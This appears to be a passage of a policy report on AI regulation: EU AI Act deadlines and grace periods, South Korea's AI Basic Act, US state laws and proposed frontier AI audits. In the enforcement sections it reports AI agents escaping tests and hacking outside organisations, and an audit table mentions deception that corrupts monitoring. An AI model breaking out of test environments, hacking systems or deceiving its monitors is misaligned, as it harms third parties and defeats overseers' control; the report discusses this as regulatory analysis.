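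Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and approve notified bodies. Many missed the date. Governments were still struggling to appoint enforcers in early 2026, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. The delay also held up the assessors, because a notified body cannot get approval in a country that has not named an authority to approve it.

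The 2026 amendment did not move that deadline. A state without an authority is still in breach, while companies got more time partly because of such breaches. The Commission can take the state to court, but litigation is slow and does not produce trained inspectors.

As a stopgap, the amendment lets notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices assess the AI in them too, if their existing approval covers certain requirements on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment's preamble describes this as an 18-month power, which would end about six months before the product duties begin. The binding article contains only the application deadline, so bodies that have applied can probably continue after the 18 months, but the Commission should confirm this.

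### A start date that depended on the standards

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties once the missing material was available. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces the draft text, under which the Commission would first adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would apply to listed uses six months after that decision and to products twelve months after it, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. If the Commission made no decision, the duties would still apply on a final "backstop" date.

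The Council and the Parliament both rejected the condition and chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that legislators separated the AI changes from a wider package to pass them before August.

| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
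| Listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after its decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after its decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The final dates are the same as the proposed backstops. Legislators therefore gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed and removed the possibility of an earlier start.

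Their main reason was certainty. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* complained that the proposal left businesses without a fixed deadline, because the Commission could trigger the countdown whenever it judged the support adequate. A company might have had only six months' notice, which is short if it needs to collect new test data or renegotiate contracts with suppliers. With a fixed date, it can plan its budget and hiring even if it doesn't yet know all of what the standard will require.

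The difference in timing was probably small. To bring forward the duties on listed uses, the Commission would have had to decide before 2 June 2027. If every standard had been ready at the end of March and the Commission had acted at once, the duties would have begun about two months before the fixed date.

The two designs also give companies different incentives when they help draft the standards. Under a conditional date, a company with experts on the committee can gain from slow drafting, because the duty does not apply until the standard is finished. Los Angeles had the same problem with carmakers in the 1950s. A backstop limits this gain but does not remove it. Under a fixed date, slow drafting leaves the company less time to use the standard, which gives it a reason to finish early.

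That reason depends on the company believing that the date will hold. If it expects another extension, an unfinished standard is the best argument for one, and the fixed date starts to work like a deadline that applies only once the standard is ready, with no final date if it never is.

A conditional date also gives the Commission more discretion. "Adequate measures" could have meant a full set of standards or just some official guidance, and companies and campaigners would have pressed for opposite readings. To move a fixed date, the Commission has to propose a new law, and the Parliament and the Council have to agree. This extension still became law eight months after it was proposed.

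Legislators could also have staged the duties by subject, starting with those whose standards were nearly ready. The EU's data-protection authorities suggested something similar in January 2026, when they asked legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency. Staging would have been untidy, since a company's quality system also has to cover its risk management and data practices. But it would have put some of the postponed duties into force sooner and shown firms that legislators would keep to parts of the timetable.

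### Systems already on the market

The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption has no end date for most private users. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) projects that the Act will take full effect in 2028, but an unchanged system that a bank or employer uses might never have to comply.

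Because the exemption covers whole designs rather than individual units, a provider of hiring software could sign up one customer in November 2027 and thousands more in 2028.

The original Act set the cut-off at 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The duties for AI in products were due to begin a year later, so a product system launched during that year would have had to comply once they began. The amendment ties the cut-off to the new application dates, a change the Commission had proposed, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy noted. The cut-off is therefore 16 months later for listed uses and two years later for products.

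A later cut-off exempts designs launched during the extension and lets older designs change significantly without losing their exemption. Suppose that 1,000 designs for listed uses were on sale in August 2026 and that providers launch 50 new ones a month. A 16-month extension exempts 800 new designs. If providers also significantly change 200 of the older designs in that time, the extension leaves 1,000 more designs exempt than the original date would have. If providers then withdraw or significantly change a quarter of the remaining additional designs each year, 750 are still exempt after one year and about 560 after two.

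Legislators could have postponed the duties without moving the cut-off. A system launched in 2027 would then have had to comply only from December. Legislators did something similar in the same amendment for the duty to mark AI-generated images and text. Systems launched before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply, and later ones must comply from the start.

Public authorities get less leeway, because providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. New systems for public authorities must comply from the normal application date. The original Act already contained the 2030 limit on the exemption, although the law firm Cooley presents it as a 2026 deadline that the amendment extended. Because the amendment moved the cut-off but not the 2030 date, the longest exemption for a listed use in the public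 sector shrank from four years to two years and eight months.

### What counts as a significant change

The amendment does not define a significant change. Its preamble lets a provider keep selling an exempt system as long as the design "remains unchanged", but applies the full duties only after a "significant" change. This leaves unclear whether a small change ends the exemption. Most lawyers will probably conclude that it does not, because the binding article also uses the word "significant".

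The original Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. But a legacy system never had such an assessment, so nobody has a record of which changes the provider planned.

For the hiring software, a new screen layout should not count. Using the software to decide promotions as well as rank applicants almost certainly would, because that changes its purpose. Retraining it every year on recent applications is harder to classify, as is replacing the underlying language model without changing what the customer sees. Providers routinely make changes like these, so how many systems the exemption covers in practice depends largely on how authorities treat them.

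Some systems can also behave differently without being deliberately redesigned. Nannini and colleagues conclude that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision and may adapt as they run, cannot currently meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts. A provider of an older agent might still argue that its design had not changed.

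The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid improvements. If a redesign would make a hiring system fairer but also end its exemption and add €300,000 in compliance costs, the provider may keep selling the old version. US air-pollution law had a similar effect on old power plants, whose owners could avoid the rules for new plants by putting off major upgrades. Setting a date when the exemption ends for every legacy system would weaken this incentive, because providers would eventually have to pay for compliance anyway.

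### The arguments over the delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. A Commission spokesman publicly ruled out any pause or grace period. Four months later the Commission proposed the postponement. A company that believed the spokesman and spent money to comply on time may be less willing to do the same before December 2027.

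The strongest argument for delay is that companies would have had to build compliance systems without knowing the accepted tests, then perhaps rebuild them when the standards arrived. The European Union concluded that late support measures risked raising costs significantly, and that keeping the original date did not justify this. It also wanted to avoid different interpretations in different countries. Both problems are likely to hurt small companies most, because they are less able to afford lawyers to defend their own methods.

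More than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package in November 2025 as a retreat from fundamental rights. The delay gives companies another 16 months to comply with the rules for high-risk AI. Most of any harm falls on people who had no say in the delay, such as job and loan applicants, who go without the Act's protections during that time. Data-protection and discrimination law still apply, but a rejected applicant may find it harder to prove discrimination if the provider has no duty to keep logs or test its data for bias.

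Companies that prepared early also lose out. A provider that spent €300,000 to be ready in 2026 must compete until December 2027 with rivals that have not, and for longer with those whose systems are exempt. Some of the work will have lasting benefits, such as better records and fewer biased results. The amendment could have rewarded these companies, for instance by letting them register their compliance publicly before the new date.

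Some delay was probably unavoidable, since even the quality-management standard was not ready. Giving every company the maximum delay and asking for nothing in return is harder to justify. Medical-device manufacturers had to sign a contract with an assessor to get more time. AI providers could have been required to file a compliance plan or name the people responsible for compliance, which would also have shown authorities who was falling behind.

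### Whether the standards will arrive in time

The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, is finished. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard mainly supports Article 17, which covers how a provider organises its work, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that it "changes everything". It can help a company show that it is well run, but not that its hiring software is accurate.

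Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists where most of the other drafts stood in July.

| Standard | Status |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Adopted July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | Consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Data quality | With the Commission; consultation expected in September 2026 |
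| Bias | With the Commission; consultation expected in September 2026 |

The Commission cited the quality-management standard about nine months after the consultation on it ended. At that pace, it would cite the risk-management and cybersecurity standards around the end of April 2027, seven months before the duties on listed uses begin. If the consultations on data quality and bias opened in September and lasted three months, those standards would follow in about September 2027, less than three months before the duties begin. Skipping the vote could shorten the process, but the reviews may also find problems that take longer to fix.

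The Commission's proposal would have allowed six months between its decision and the start of the duties on listed uses. By that measure, companies would have just enough time with the standards on risk management and cybersecurity, but too little with those on data quality and bias, which are central to the risk that a hiring or credit system treats people unfairly. Providers of AI in products have until August 2028, so they would probably have almost a year with the full set of standards.

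The same organisations have other work to do. The joint AI committee has 35 standards under development, according to the Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, though not all of them support the Act. The amendment also requires the Commission to request unified standards covering both the AI Act and product law, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These should eventually save companies from following two sets of rules, but drafting them could take up the same experts' time in 2027. The main duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act start nine days after those on listed AI uses. That law's first supporting standard was published only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

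The Commission could reduce the pressure for a second extension by preparing common specifications on data quality and bias now, in case the standards are late. It could also announce by mid-2027 what evidence authorities should accept from a company if a standard is still missing in December. Companies would then know what to work towards and have less excuse to wait for a draft standard to be finished.

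## AI duties that bind before fines or audits begin

The EU postponed its high-risk duties before they took effect, so companies that waited did not break the law. Its duties for developers of AI models did take effect, in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could neither investigate breaches nor fine anyone for them. South Korea put its AI law into force in January 2026 and promised not to investigate companies for at least a year. US states have mostly let penalties start on the same day as the duty, though Colorado has repeatedly moved that date.

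| Law | What binds first | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Documentation, copyright and safety duties from release | Investigations and fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU, older general-purpose models | Nothing until 2 August 2027 | The same duties, with fines possible at once |
| EU, marking of AI-generated content | Systems launched since 2 August 2026 | Older systems from 2 December 2026 |
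| South Korea, AI Basic Act | All duties from 22 January 2026 | Investigations and fines from 22 January 2027 at the earliest |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, incident reports and penalties from 1 January 2026 | – |
| New York, RAISE Act | Registration from November 2026 | Remaining duties and penalties from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers' own safety documents | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
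| Colorado, AI law | Nothing yet; legislators moved the date from February to June 2026 | A narrower law from January 2027 |

### The grace year for AI models

A general-purpose model can end up in thousands of products that its provider never sees, so the AI Act gives the provider its own duties. Every provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as a cyberattack or a loss of human control. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

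Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Developers will have retired many of those models by then. But the Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large training run as the same model, so a company that keeps refining a base model from early 2025 may be able to claim the later date for a version it released in 2026.

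Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes signatories' commitments, which include keeping old versions of a model's documentation for ten years and giving the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it.

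When the Code came out, the Commission promised that if a signatory did not carry out all its commitments straight after signing, the AI Office would assume good faith for the first year and help it comply, rather than treat it as having broken the Code or the Act. From 2 August 2026 the Commission would enforce full compliance, with fines if necessary.

This was a grace period in the strict sense, but companies that refused to sign got nearly the same treatment, because the Office had no power to fine them either. The promise may help signatories more later, because only they can cite it if the Office looks into how a company handled a model released in October 2025. Soares listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

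Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls supervision during that year "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In practice, the Office depended on what companies chose to offer. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model whose hacking skills had alarmed governments, but had not obtained access. A spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked for it. The British government's AI Security Institute was already testing Mythos, although Britain has no AI Act.

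Informal contact gave the Commission some early warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Officials said both companies told the Commission before the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

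The grace year did less for companies that stayed out of the informal talks. When it ended, more than 30 AI companies had neither joined them nor published a summary of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Publishing a summary is one of the easier duties to check because anyone can look for it on the company's website. But outsiders cannot calculate an adoption rate from this figure without knowing how many providers must publish a summary.

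### Questions, but no fine yet

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler, though Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. The office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor a model once it is on sale. It also sent requests to the 30-odd companies without training summaries. The Commission did not name the recipients.

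A request of this kind comes before any formal case. It must set a deadline and state that the company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Office can test the model. The fine for breaking the duties on models can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

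The summer's hacking incidents soon became the main test of the new powers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, in which case a duty to report incidents cannot be enough.

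The two companies replied on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, published by the French technology site KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. By then the Office had held its powers for four months without announcing a formal case or a fine against a model provider.

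Press reports make the Commission's progress hard to follow. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* announced an investigation in October, when the Office had sent only requests for information. The difference matters to the companies because a request can end with a satisfactory answer and no public finding.

A case over the incidents would also raise the question, left open during the grace year, of whether the Act applies to models that escaped during tests. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Either argument could end up in court, but the second looks stronger where the company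 already sells a closely related model in the EU, since the Act requires providers of the most capable models to deal with risks that arise from the models' development.

Campaigners wanted the Office to move quickly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, told Soares the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. But four months is a short time to build a case against companies that can afford to fight it. Virkkunen also said information requests always come first. An executive at the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

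The Office's size and politics give reason to doubt that it will act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030. Politics may matter more. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened to retaliate. Kleit's model, in which a bureau wants to enforce and an executive may overrule it, fits this situation well because the AI Office belongs to the Commission, whose leaders also have to manage trade with the United States.

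### Marking AI-generated content

The EU's rules on AI-generated content had a much shorter grace period. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to be identified as AI and deepfakes have needed a label. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark in the images, sound, video and text their systems generate. For systems launched before 2 August, the marking duty began only on 2 December, according to White & Case.

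That covers nearly every popular generator, so for four months the marking duty applied mainly to new ones. The delay was probably reasonable, because a provider can build marking into a new system but has to add it to an old one that millions of people already use. The Commission also had a voluntary code ready on the first day, with a list of more than 180 signatories, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A signatory has a documented method to show an authority, though signing does not prove that its marks work.

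Researchers could check that by generating 100 images with each of 20 services in November and again in December, then counting how many carry a readable mark. Services launched after August would serve as a comparison, because their duty did not change in December. The researchers would have to collect each image directly from the service, since social networks often strip hidden data when they compress a picture.

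The AI Office enforces the duties for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce them for most other systems. Many countries were late to name those authorities, and where none exists, a small image generator has in practice had an unannounced grace period.

### South Korea's open-ended grace period

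South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry planned a grace period of at least a year, during which it would advise companies instead of investigating or penalizing them, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Officials said they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. Companies therefore know the earliest date enforcement could begin but not the latest, whereas US truck inspectors gave drivers a single date and kept to it.

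The ministry told reporters that investigations and fines would not apply "in principle", according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"*. The phrase seems to allow exceptions.

Two of the Act's three sets of duties applied to almost nobody at first. The safety duties cover models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the government said in January that virtually no model in the world qualified (the broadcaster SBS, *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*). Some outside estimates had already put xAI's Grok 4 above that figure, but the ministry also considers a model's purpose and risks. The duties on "high-impact" AI apply only when a system makes important decisions without human involvement. The ministry's only example was a car that can drive itself without a human ready to take over. Software that recommends job applicants to a manager is outside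 the rule.

That left transparency as the only duty with much practical effect. Companies must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output, with stricter rules for deepfakes. The ministry estimated that the Act covered about 1,800 of the country's 2,500 AI companies. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) explains that it applies to companies offering AI services, including foreign ones, but not to the people who use them.

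Many companies were not ready for the Act. Startup Alliance surveyed 101 AI start-ups in December 2025 and found that 2 per cent had a working compliance system, according to the Segye Ilbo article *모호한 규제·거래비 상승… 리스크 안고 '불안한 출발'*. The large telecoms firms and the internet company Kakao had already prepared, but several well-known games still lacked the required notices after the Act took effect. An employee of one games company said it would work out how to comply during the grace period. That is a sensible use of the time if the company does the work, but the ministry will not check before 2027.

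Meanwhile, the ministry has mainly been running a support desk. By late September 2026 it had received 461 online enquiries, of which 212, or 46 per cent, concerned transparency (조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Even if each enquiry came from a different one of the 1,800 companies within the Act's scope, about three-quarters of them had never enquired online. Some will have telephoned or asked their own lawyers, and others may have seen no hurry.

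While the government advised companies on the rules, it was preparing to change them. In March the ministry set up a group of about 40 experts to propose reforms by the end of the year, according to ZDNet Korea's *과기정통부, AI 기본법 손본다…제도개선 연구반 출범*. Members of the National Assembly filed nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One bill would exempt minor edits such as colour correction from labelling. Another would have model developers add machine-readable marks and leave visible labels to the companies that run services. A third would add AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact category. A company that builds a labelling system now may have to rebuild it, which gives it a reason to wait, as unfinished standards did for companies in the EU.

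The ministry is also rewriting its guideline on which systems count as high-impact. It aims to publish the new version in January 2027, or by mid-year at the latest, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (서울신문 (2026), *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화*). The grace period could end on 22 January, so if the guideline is delayed until June, companies could face penalties for up to five months without the new guideline. In mid-November a lawyer warned that it was still unclear who owed which duties and how victims would get redress if an AI system caused an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

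All this gives the ministry a good argument for an extension, but press reports up to that point mention no decision to grant one. In April, Choi Min-hee, chair of the Assembly's science committee, rejected calls to defer the rules further. She said the country should run the law for a year before discussing it, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 규제유예 안된다...가이드라인 없으면 기업 위험*.

The end of the grace period may change less than companies fear. The Korea Herald reports that the government will first order a company to correct a breach and fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), while the EU's is €15 million, roughly 800 times as much. Civil-society groups called the penalties too weak to deter anyone. A larger fine would not help much by itself, because under the process the Herald describes, a company could still wait for an order, comply and pay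 nothing.

The ministry also gave up its best source of information on compliance when it suspended investigations as well as fines. US truck inspectors kept recording violations during their lenient period, but South Korea will begin enforcement without knowing how many of its 1,800 companies complied in the first year. The ministry could still estimate compliance cheaply by checking the labels of a random sample of services before the grace period ends and publishing the total without naming anyone.

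### Dates in the American states

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026 with no grace period. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

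The first public allegation came within six weeks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

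The dispute shows a weakness in holding companies to their own rules. If OpenAI wrote an ambiguous sentence, it benefits from the ambiguity and can rewrite the sentence before the next release. California would have to decide how a reasonable reader would understand the framework, and the public does not yet know whether it has tried. Later incidents may have received more attention. Virkkunen told ECO in November that several US states, which she did not name, were investigating the escapes from testing.

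New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but starts a year later, on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Registration began in November 2026, so the state should have a list of the companies it supervises before their other duties apply. The EU lacked this simple first phase, so the AI Office had to work out for itself which companies were required to provide a training summary.

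Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so Illinois is unlikely to face the queue of tens of thousands of companies that overwhelmed the Pentagon's plans. It may instead struggle to find auditors who understand the models and have no financial ties to their developers. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass easily.

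Two California bills dealt with auditors. As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditor misconduct. SB 813 would originally have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would reward early compliance, which few provisions in other laws do. But developers would choose and pay their certifier, so a certifier might win customers by being lenient unless the state were willing to revoke its licence.

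Colorado never enforced its 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The law was due to begin in February 2026, but the legislature moved the date to June after companies complained about the cost and the governor asked for changes. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department took its side. In May, legislators replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. Companies that had spent money to be ready by February 2026 had prepared for duties that never applied in their original form. Firms deciding whether to prepare for January 2027 will remember this, although the new law's narrower scope should make it easier for the state to keep to that date.

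### Whether Washington will cancel the dates

States do not fully control their deadlines, because Congress can override their AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order in which he created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

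Even a failed attempt can affect what firms do. In the waiting model, where a firm that waits gains 12 if the deadline slips and loses 60 if it holds, a firm complies if it sees a 20 per cent chance that the state will enforce its law. If the firm also sees a 25 per cent chance that Washington will cancel the law first, the chance of enforcement falls to 15 per cent, and waiting is now worth

12 × 0.85 − 60 × 0.15 = 1.2

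so the firm waits. A state with a stronger reputation has more room. If the firm puts the state's own chance of enforcing at 90 per cent, it will still comply even when it thinks Washington is 75 per cent likely to intervene, because the remaining chance is 22.5 per cent. Talk of federal preemption therefore does most damage to laws that firms already doubted, and Colorado's was one of them.

The largest AI developers have less reason than these numbers imply to delay compliance in the hope that Congress will preempt state AI laws. They must assess and document serious risks for the EU whatever Congress does, and they can use much of that work to comply with California and New York law. A Colorado landlord that uses AI to screen tenants has no EU duties to give it the same reason to prepare.

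*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Congress now looks less likely to ban state AI laws without replacing them, but it could still substitute a federal standard. A stricter federal law would create the same uncertainty about dates as a weaker one. Congress could avoid some of that uncertainty by keeping each state duty in force until the corresponding federal duty begins.

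### What outsiders can see

A published grace period lets outsiders check whether the authority keeps to its terms. They can see when the period starts, which duties it covers and, if it has an end date, whether penalties become available that day. They can then look for the first requests and orders. The EU kept to its published terms when its grace year ended in August 2026. South Korea's grace period will be harder to judge in January 2027, because the government never committed to ending it after a year.

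When an authority says nothing, the same silence can mean that it has cleared the company, is still investigating, is negotiating in private or never opened the complaint. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a state is investigating, and that 40 per cent of real investigations produce a public result within a year. After a silent year, the chance that the state is investigating falls only to

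0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5 per cent

so a watchdog group should not conclude much from it. The company is better informed, because it knows whether anybody has asked it questions. A company that has broken the law and heard nothing for a year will probably take fewer precautions with its next model, and its competitors may do the same if they hear about it.

The public can check compliance with some duties without the authority's help. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a safety framework or a training summary, and researchers can test whether images carry a mark. But almost nobody outside a company can tell whether it followed its framework during a private test. Three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers make this point about the EU in an open letter that Uuk describes. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check what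 developers declare about matters such as computing power and test results.

Authorities rely on insiders to report breaches that are hard to see from outside. The EU's anonymous whistleblower tool accepts reports from people who work with model providers, and companies that build products on a model can complain formally about its developer. Help Net Security explains that members of the public cannot use the main complaint tool to report breaches of the duties on models. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, and from 2027 the state's emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incident reports it receives.

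The AI Office or a state attorney general could reveal more without naming any company by publishing, twice a year, how many complaints it had received, how many it had closed without action and how many were still open. A rising number of old, open cases would suggest too few staff, and a large number closed without action would at least show that the authority had reviewed them.

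## Proposals for phased safety standards for frontier AI

The AI laws in force mostly require developers to write safety documents and follow them. Proposals for regulating "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, would add independent checks, tests that a model must pass and, in some versions, the power to stop a company from training a model. Nearly all the proposals would introduce these requirements in steps. They differ mainly in what would trigger the next step, which could be evidence of danger, a date, a test result or a company's size.

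### From voluntary standards to licences

Anderljung and colleagues proposed an early sequence for phasing in standards in 2023. Companies would first certify themselves against voluntary standards, which would help build the expertise regulators need later. A supervisory authority could then make the standards compulsory. It could name and fine companies that broke them and, in the worst cases, bar those companies from the market. At the strictest level, a developer would need a licence to release a model widely, and possibly to train it.

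The sequence has no timetable. Governments could start supporting standards and collecting information at once, but licences would make sense only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. The argument for licensing training as well as release is that someone could steal a model before its release, and companies often use models internally first. US regulators already control some research this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly, and laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens must register and admit inspectors.

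Several contributors to the 2023 paper worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could afford a licence more easily than a new competitor. The paper acknowledges that regulation can strengthen established companies and suggests subsidies for smaller ones. California has since combined self-regulation with fines in SB 53.

### From disclosure to audits

A company can publish a safety framework without following it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, proposed that companies hire independent reviewers to check whether they follow their frameworks. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and G42, had promised such reviews.

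In the least demanding version, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces that a review has taken place but does not have to delay any action until the result is known. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical experts also examine internal reports, codebases and monitoring systems every 12 months, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A company could truthfully call either an independent review, so a law that required only "a review" would probably result in the least demanding version.

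Reviewers also create a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. A similar breach at an AI developer could expose the model. Companies can reduce the risk by limiting what each reviewer sees and logging every file the reviewer opens.

These reviews check whether a company follows its framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors judge both and defines four levels of assurance.

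| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Available |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
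| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The estimates for levels 3 and 4 assume large investments soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. They propose that governments start by requiring audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as defence. Legislators could later make audits compulsory for any company above the thresholds that already trigger disclosure duties, though the researchers don't commit to this.

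Cost, the main complaint against the Pentagon's suspended certification scheme, is a weak objection to auditing frontier AI developers. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for California's main duties, would spend about 0.2 per cent of it on a $1 million audit. The small number of clients is a bigger problem. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A firm whose only clients were five frontier developers would get 20 per cent of its fees from each on average. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit, and want auditors to find a way of being paid that does not depend on the companies they audit.

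### Measured capability as the trigger

Many company frameworks already use capability thresholds instead of dates. The company describes a dangerous capability in advance and promises to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews complaints about these thresholds, including that they are vague. For example, OpenAI's framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and two careful observers could disagree about whether a model provided it.

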